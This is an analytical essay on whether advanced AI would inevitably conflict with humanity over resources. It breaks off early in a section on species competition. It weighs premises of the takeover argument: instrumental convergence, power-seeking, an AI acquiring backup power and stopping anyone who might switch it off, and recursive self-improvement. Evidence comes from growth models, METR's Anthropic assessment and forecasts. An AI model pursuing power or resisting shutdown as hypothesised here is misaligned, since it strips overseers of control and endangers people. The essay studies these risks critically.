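# Would Advanced AI Inevitably Come into Conflict with Humanity over Resources?

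## The argument and what each step assumes

Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would come into conflict with humanity over energy, matter and space, and that humanity would lose. In their argument, machines first match people at intellectual work, then improve themselves until they far surpass people, and then divert the sunlight, land and materials that people live on to other uses. Some writers conclude from this argument that such a conflict is possible, others that it is likely, and others that it is inevitable.

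Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field. Self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, whether it changes itself or builds a successor. An intelligence explosion is self-improvement in which each gain arrives faster than the one before.

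A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal, as a person saving for a house wants money. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. A final goal is satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully. Keeping one building at 20 degrees is a satiable goal, unlike making as many paperclips as possible. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what people want of it. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, with or without extinction. For example, an AI would disempower people if it took most of the solar system and left them alive on a small share of it.

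Different writers contributed the steps over sixty years. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would design still better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that robot industries, competing with one another for matter, energy and space, would push the price of all three beyond what humans could afford. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal-directed system would try to protect itself and acquire resources, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combined these ideas into a forecast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

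Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's own statement of the case, *The Problem* (2024), concludes that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably end in human extinction. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, listed 21 of its beliefs about AI. In *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs*, benwr and Ladish (2024) offered at least $20 for the best evidence for each belief and at least $20 for the best evidence against it. One of the 21 is a short version of the resource argument: powerful misaligned AI would in the long run take for itself some resources that people need, above all usable energy.

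### The seven premises

Written out in steps, the argument needs all of the following.

1. People can build human-level AI.
2. Human-level AI can do AI research.
3. The gains compound far past human ability.
4. Once such a system acts where humans live, their future depends on what it does.
5. More energy, matter and space always serve its goals.
6. It does not value human survival enough to pay for it.
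7. No deal, law or rival restrains it.

The usual case for premise 1 is that the brain is only one of many possible physical machines, and that it works under tight physical limits. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. MIRI adds that giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes just means connecting ten times as many chips. These are good reasons to think that human-level AI is possible, but the conclusion also requires that someone build it. If a lasting worldwide ban prevented that, the conclusion wouldn't follow, even though premise 1 would still be true.

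Premise 2 follows almost directly from the definition of human-level AI, since AI research is intellectual work. Premise 3 is harder to support. MIRI's *The Problem* supports it with the example of the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times without waiting on the outside world. AI research needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time to run. MIRI acknowledges that the time needed for tests also limits technology in general, so a civilisation that thought 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster.

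Premise 4 concerns only dependence, so a benevolent superintelligence would satisfy it as fully as a hostile one. People who defend the premise often point to chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on human decisions. Carlsmith calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people have a good deal of control over the AI they build. The premise seems most likely to hold for a superintelligence that already runs laboratories, factories or weapons. For a system with none of these, it depends on how well the system could persuade or pay people to act on its behalf.

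The word "always" makes premise 5 much stronger than anything Bostrom claimed in 2012. His thesis covers a wide range of final goals, and MIRI likewise writes that power and resources further "most AI goals". The standard reply to the objection that satiable goals are an exception is that extra resources make success more certain. A system whose only goal is to keep one building at 20 degrees could use a backup power station, then a second one, then a way to stop anyone who might switch it off. Each addition helps less than the last, but even a tiny gain is worth having if getting it sacrifices nothing else the system cares about. The premise can hold for satiable goals on that condition. Researchers have proved versions of the claim for idealised agents, though the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the leading proofs support what the argument needs.

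Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that power would help an agent reach its goals, and the second is that the agent would pursue power. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs a third and much stronger claim, that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, so it needs premise 6 as well as premise 5.

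MIRI supports premise 6 mainly by pointing to how developers make AI. They train a modern system by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, and several different sets of goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. MIRI cites natural selection as a precedent, because it favoured people who ate well and produced people who love sugar and fat. A system trained to behave helpfully might similarly end up caring about something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training.

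Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but replies that the argument works only if the misalignment is extreme. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned but threaten nobody. He also tested a classic example, in which a superintelligence gives everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, by putting the case to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. MIRI holds that a system can answer an ethics test correctly without having the values, and a chat with a model that has no power to act cannot settle whether MIRI is right. Thorstad's point about extreme misalignment is harder to dismiss. Premise 6 compares how much the AI values people with what it would give up by sparing them, so an AI that cared about people only a little would still spare them if it had to give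 up little enough.

How much an AI would give up by leaving people the energy they need depends on how large a share of the available energy that is. Palisade claims that sufficiently advanced AI would monopolise every energy source, including fossil fuels, geothermal heat and sunlight, and makes no exception for people's needs. The extreme case is a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Milan W, a reader replying to benwr and Ladish, argued that even a superintelligence faces opportunity costs and might find it easier, at least for a while, to mine asteroids and collect solar power in orbit. Milan W also observed that most people in rich countries want some chimpanzees to go on living independently. An AI with that much regard for people could still take everything within reach except Earth. Humanity would then have lost nearly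 all of its possible future without a life-or-death conflict.

Premise 7 has to rule out several things, including mutually beneficial trade. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, so a superintelligence might still find people worth trading with. MIRI answers that trade loses its appeal once one side gains more from overpowering the other, and gives the example of horses, which people replaced when cars arrived. Even a deal that would benefit both sides can fail because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later, which economists call a commitment problem. Palisade expects AI systems to bargain with each other and leave people out. But it also expects early misaligned systems to need people to do physical work for months or years, which would give people something to bargain with during that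 period. Palisade guesses that people would instead willingly use that time to build their own replacements.

### What "inevitable" demands

Showing that the conflict is possible takes only one coherent scenario that is consistent with physics and makes all seven premises true. Showing that it is likely requires the probability that all seven are true to be above one half. Showing that it is inevitable requires each premise to hold on every course that people could realistically take, including regulating AI, delaying it or declining to build it.

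Small doubts add up quickly over seven steps. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each premise, given that all the earlier ones are true. The probability that all seven are true is then 0.9⁷, or about 48%. That person should still regard the conclusion as slightly less likely than not, despite finding every step very plausible. Being 90% confident in the whole chain requires an average confidence of about 98.5% per step, and being 99% confident requires nearly 99.9%.

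The phrase "given that all the earlier ones are true" matters because seven premises that each have a 90% chance when judged separately could have a joint probability anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how they are correlated. These premises are positively correlated to some extent. A law that would restrain an ordinary company might do little against a superintelligence, so anyone who judges premise 7 by picturing today's AI will underestimate its probability.

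Carlsmith built his own version with such conditional probabilities in mind. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best people at tasks that confer power.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
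4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of the whole chain at about 5% in April 2021 and raised this to more than 10% in May 2022, calling the original number "highly-unstable". Six premises with an average probability of 61% multiply to about 5%, and an average of 68% gives about 10%, so neither total implies that he found the steps far-fetched.

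Unlike the seven-step version, his needs no intelligence explosion and no single AI that comes to dominate the world. Its second premise adds a motive to build the systems, which "people can build" leaves out. His version is about power in general, of which resources such as energy and space are only a part, and it ends in disempowerment, which people might survive. It also leaves room for a warning between the fourth and fifth premises, since people who had just suffered a trillion dollars of damage would have a strong reason to shut systems down.

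Critics of multiplying premises object that a chain of steps describes only one route to disaster, when there are several. MIRI describes three: a superintelligence might take the resources people live on, remove people because they could threaten it (for instance by building a rival), or make Earth uninhabitable through the heat and waste of its own industry. Additional routes raise the total probability, but how much depends on what they have in common. Removing people as a threat doesn't require premise 5, and Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't require premises 2 and 3. All of them still require that people build the AI, that their future comes to depend on it, that it places little value on their survival and that nothing restrains it. If each of those four premises has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the total probability cannot exceed about 66%, however many routes depend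 on them.

Facing the risk year after year could support the pessimist's case more than variety does. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century, and over enough centuries it approaches certainty. That reasoning assumes the yearly risk never falls towards zero, as it might if people learned to build AI safely or if the first superintelligence were benign and guarded against other superintelligences.

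### How opinion is spread

MIRI's research leadership is close to the top of the range, putting the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%". In the seven-step version of the argument, that requires an average probability of at least 98.5% per premise. The estimate assumes that governments do not respond aggressively and soon, and the last part of MIRI's essay explains how an international halt could avert the catastrophe. So even MIRI's leadership does not regard the conflict as strictly inevitable, but it thinks conflict is close to certain if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

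Most AI researchers give much lower probabilities, though still far from zero. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed them since 2016, and its latest results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from people who had published at leading AI venues. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI.

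The "over half" figure may not show a rise in worry since the previous survey, in 2023, because the results depend on how the question is worded. On one version that year, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, raised by a minority with very high estimates, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts. But Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, and one wording already had a median of 10%, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. These questions also combine extinction with disempowerment and cover any cause, including people who use AI as a weapon, so they measure general alarm and only indirectly measure belief in a struggle over resources.

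Estimates from individuals are looser still. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects views ranging from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% to deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun's view that the danger is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three researchers whose numbers cannot be compared. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% within a decade, Geoffrey Irving about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, has at various times said 10% within 20 years, more than 50%, and 10% to 20%. He told CNN in August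 2026 that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

Breaking the total into parts doesn't remove the guesswork. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of catastrophe into four components and shows that plausible-looking values for them can reproduce experts' totals from 0% to almost 100%. Using six or seven premises leaves the same freedom to choose values. But the steps can show where people disagree. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, which disagree at different steps. One expects AI to replace much human work without becoming powerful enough to overturn the existing order, in effect rejecting premise 3. Another expects superintelligence soon but believes that its makers will control it and use it to dominate everyone else. The third shares the second's expectations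 about the technology but predicts extinction or disempowerment because it disagrees about control.

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked about such beliefs directly. Of the 1,090 AI experts invited, 111 responded, and their views fell into two clusters. One group regards AI as a controllable tool, thinks people can always turn it off, and considers the risks overstated. The other regards future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and the least worried people tended to know the least about such ideas. Field concludes that researchers should explain their concepts better. But worry could equally lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

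Field's results also suggest that experts disagree less over the premise about what an AI would want than over the premise that people couldn't stop it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers and academics gave similar answers on whether advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control (3.7 and 3.4), but very different answers on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (1.3 and 2.9). These figures are rough, because only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

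## Models and measurements of AI improving itself

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed people at all intellectual work, but he gave no reason why successive improvements would not shrink. If each new machine were half as big an advance as the one before, the machines would improve forever, but their total improvement would never exceed twice the first advance.

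The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that human-level AI will arrive, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each claim assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way, so Chalmers did not argue that superintelligence is inevitable. The last claim rests on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then build one at least another 10% more intelligent, and the gains would compound. His evidence came mostly from differences between people, such as the modest difference between Alan Turing and an average person,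 which had an enormous effect on what each could design.

The thesis doesn't specify how fast AI would improve. If each round of self-improvement brings a 10% gain, the result is an explosion if rounds take weeks, but a slow climb if each round takes longer than the last.

### The growth model and its threshold

Economists who study innovation have a standard formula for the speed of such a process. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let R be research effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

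R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ is the return to research effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to

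A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, doubling the number of AI researchers more than doubles software, which in turn more than doubles the number of researchers again.

Suppose that β = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes about 87% as long as the one before if r = 1.2, and about 115% as long if r = 0.8.

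| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42 months | 242 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 70 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and even at r = 0.8 they happen within about twenty years. So premise 3, that the gains compound far past human ability, could come true without an intelligence explosion. The value of r matters more for how long people would have to react. At r = 1.2 the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 93 months, which is physically impossible, so growth has to level off at a point the formula doesn't specify. A also measures efficiency rather than intelligence, so a thousandfold gain means that chips that used to run one AI researcher can run a thousand, which is different from making one researcher a thousand times as clever.

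Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, estimated r from the record of past research. They concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even with no additional chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They combined this range with guesses about how much automation would initially speed up research and how far software is from its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

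If r is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%, so the estimates favour acceleration only slightly. Both papers draw heavily on work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), whose estimates of r are above 1 for some kinds of software and below 1 for others. For the chess program Stockfish, r was about 0.8.

### Whether computing power stops the loop

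Researchers have to test most ideas for better AI by training models, which requires chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If the growth model uses this formula and the number of chips stays fixed, only the labour part grows with A. This reduces λ to 0.55λ, so growth accelerates only if r is above about 1.8. With r at 1.2, the loop would slow down.

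Eth and Davidson reply that algorithmic improvements have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments every time A doubles, the supply of experiments grows as fast as the supply of AI researchers, and the threshold goes back to 1. This holds only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. If testing an idea requires training a model nearly as large as the largest current one, each test will need more compute as the largest models grow.

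In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and research computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily one can replace the other. In their basic model the two are substitutes, so enough AI systems working as researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of the largest models, the two became complements, so progress with a fixed stock of chips would reach a limit however many researchers there were. With data from only four companies, the answer depends on which assumption one prefers.

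Training time is a separate limit. Training a large model from scratch takes months, about as long as the tenth doubling takes at r = 1.2. Eth and Davidson think developers could work around this, for instance by shortening training runs as software gets more efficient, though an efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to make the model more capable. None of these limits would stop progress altogether, because companies keep buying chips, but the limits could tie its pace to the construction of chip factories and power stations, which takes years.

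### Thorstad and Pinker against the explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. He thinks its defenders assume extraordinary growth without extraordinary evidence. Ideas get harder to find, and doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Growth tends to stall on whichever essential part of a process is hardest to improve, and physical limits eventually end trends such as the shrinking of transistors. In fields such as chess, Go and weather forecasting, performance has risen in roughly a straight line while computing power has grown exponentially. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers's evidence about people covers at best a short stretch near the human level, whereas an explosion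 needs proportionate gains to continue for many rounds.

His chip example is weaker than it looks. Chip density doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, which makes r nearly 5. So r was far above the threshold even though ideas about chips became much harder to find. The straight lines are also ambiguous because they depend on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, which means a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds.

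Thorstad's point about the hardest part of a process is more convincing. Suppose that programmers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to build and checking results. If AI makes coding instant but doesn't speed up the rest, they get at most twice as much done. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, applied this reasoning in reverse, using Anthropic's code output to estimate how much AI speeds up its researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One objection is that when code is easier to produce, people can try many more ideas without finding good ones any more often, in which case code output could rise sharply while research barely sped up.

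The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, objects to the idea of intelligence behind Good's argument. In his view, people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to a machine with "perfect omniscience". He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. (He also doubts that an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone, which is a separate question.)

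Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should level off just short of the human level. He adds that mental abilities tend to go together in people, and in rats, primates and birds. He says the same of AI models, since those that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in them. He also argues that Pinker's record is a reason to doubt him, because Pinker had expected progress to stall in 2019, 2022 and 2023.

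The evidence favours Alexander on whether abilities rise together. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also scores models by field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. Epoch estimates that the best overall score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress. Models are uneven, as Pinker expects, but they also improve in their weaker subjects.

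Pinker's point about the need for observation and experiment holds even if intelligence is a single quantity. How much this need slows an AI depends on the subject. A new drug has to be tested in human bodies, and a new factory has to be built before anyone can see whether it works. Most experiments in AI research are computations, so more chips and more efficient software can speed them up in a way that isn't possible for a ten-year trial. Pinker's objection therefore applies less to an explosion in software than to what a superintelligence could build afterwards.

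### How well AI does research

Premise 2 is that human-level AI can do AI research, and the growth model rests on the stronger assumption that AI does all of it. Epoch tested something close to this on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When one researcher tried something similar on his own job in February, AI failed every task. In October the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

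*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results, which included two newer models that share the top of the index. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the index rates them about equal. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the main findings. A test like this can show which parts of a job people still have to do, but not how much faster they work when AI does the other parts. A company can speed up its research a great deal before it automates any single job. Another limitation is that Epoch's staff study AI rather than build it.

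Anthropic has tested AI on research that can be scored automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence for premise 2 where a clear score exists. But people chose the faults and how to measure them, and the improvements made other, smaller models better behaved without making the agents better researchers, so this part of the work didn't create a feedback loop.

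Deciding what to work on is harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. The margin of error is about 10 points because the sample is small, so the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. If people still have to make these judgements while AI speeds up everything else, their judgement will limit how fast research can go. However, the test covers only safety proposals on paper, and a lab with enough computing power could partly make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas.

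### The speed-up at Anthropic

A feedback loop should speed up a whole company's progress, regardless of what its AI can do alone. To look for such a loop, staff from METR, a nonprofit, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that they held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, and took no payment. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

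*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

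Some readers accept the speed-up but dispute its cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled once, in 2024. OpenAI had just begun training models to reason at length before answering, and AI agents were still too weak to have helped much. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain a year later. That would explain why the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies are included, since the comparison then contains OpenAI's earlier jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise dates a general acceleration to the first reasoning models, and warns that it may not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to verify.

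A one-off gain, such as a better training method, speeds up progress to a new, steady pace, while a feedback loop keeps increasing the pace. A year of noisy scores is hardly enough to distinguish the two. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, so its case for a loop depends on what has kept the pace up since then. Anthropic redacted most of the information about that.

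Tadepalli gives a different explanation. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, they have more ideas to test, and a sensible company gives them more computing to test them with. If Anthropic increased research computing in proportion to research labour, then by Greenblatt's formula labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, or 44% of the total acceleration instead of 80%. For labour to account for 80% of the combined contribution of labour and computing, research computing would have to have grown by less than one doubling for every three doublings of labour. If extra chips became steeply more expensive, Anthropic might have bought fewer of them, and more of the acceleration would be due to AI. The distinction matters for the next few years because chips, unlike AI systems that do research, can't be copied instantly. A self-improvement loop that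 needs ever more chips is slower than the one in the growth model, and governments could restrain it by limiting the supply of chips.

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate the speed-up in labour it implies. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability comes from training computing multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling overall progress through software alone requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. On these assumptions, diminishing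 returns work strongly against the self-improvement loop, since ten times the labour only doubles the rate of progress.

The agreement between ten and twelve is less reassuring than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR saw reasons to doubt the size of even those figures. A randomised trial, in which researchers may use AI on some tasks but not others, would avoid this problem. But METR (2026) found in February that its trial with software developers was systematically missing the tasks on which AI was likely to help most, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that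 the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they grow.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

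### Forecasts

METR's findings had a large effect on professional AI forecasters. The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined METR's two main figures. If progress is 90% faster than before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. That puts the speed-up about five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the group had estimated less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even under its most aggressive assumptions.

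The group mainly forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if the humans were the best in the world. It used several methods:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
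| Extend the trend in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only outcomes that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would come close to superintelligence. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

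The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent evidence. The forecasters name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their forecast, so if nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, much of the case for 2027 no longer holds. Extending a trend also assumes that nothing will slow it, which is in dispute. Only the full model includes the feedback from automation, and its prediction of the present has just proved badly wrong. Keeping only the runs that match an outcome to which the model gave a very low probability means relying on its most extreme settings. Adding METR's estimate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May moves the model's dates later, even though a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is just what a feedback loop would produce. The forecasters looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

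Their record so far includes errors in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numbers for 2025 and found that progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his forecast for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. Others also underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that 2027 was the scenario authors' single most likely year when they published it, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

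None of these forecasts presents the outcome as fixed. The November dates are conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues published them to argue for slowing down. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, before any company uses a misaligned AI system as a researcher to build its successors.

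## Comparisons with species and societies that met a stronger rival

Premise 4 says that if AI comes to far surpass people, their future will depend on what it does once it acts where they live. Nobody has met a superintelligence, so writers who defend the premise point to species and societies that met a more capable rival. Sometimes the stronger party harmed the weaker one deliberately, as hunters do when they kill animals for meat. But the stronger party could also determine the weaker one's fate without any hostility. Sometimes the harm was a side effect, as when farmers clear a forest for crops and the animals in it starve, and sometimes the weaker party came to depend on the stronger one, as cattle depend on farmers for feed.

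### When two species can share a habitat

Biology has its own version of the resource argument, the competitive exclusion principle. If two species depend on the same limited resource, the one with even a slight advantage eventually displaces the other. The usual model is due to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked in the 1920s. Let N1 and N2 be the sizes of the two populations, and let K1 and K2 be the largest populations that the habitat could support if each species had it to itself. Species 1 then grows, per head, at the rate

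r1 × (1 − (N1 + a12·N2) / K1)

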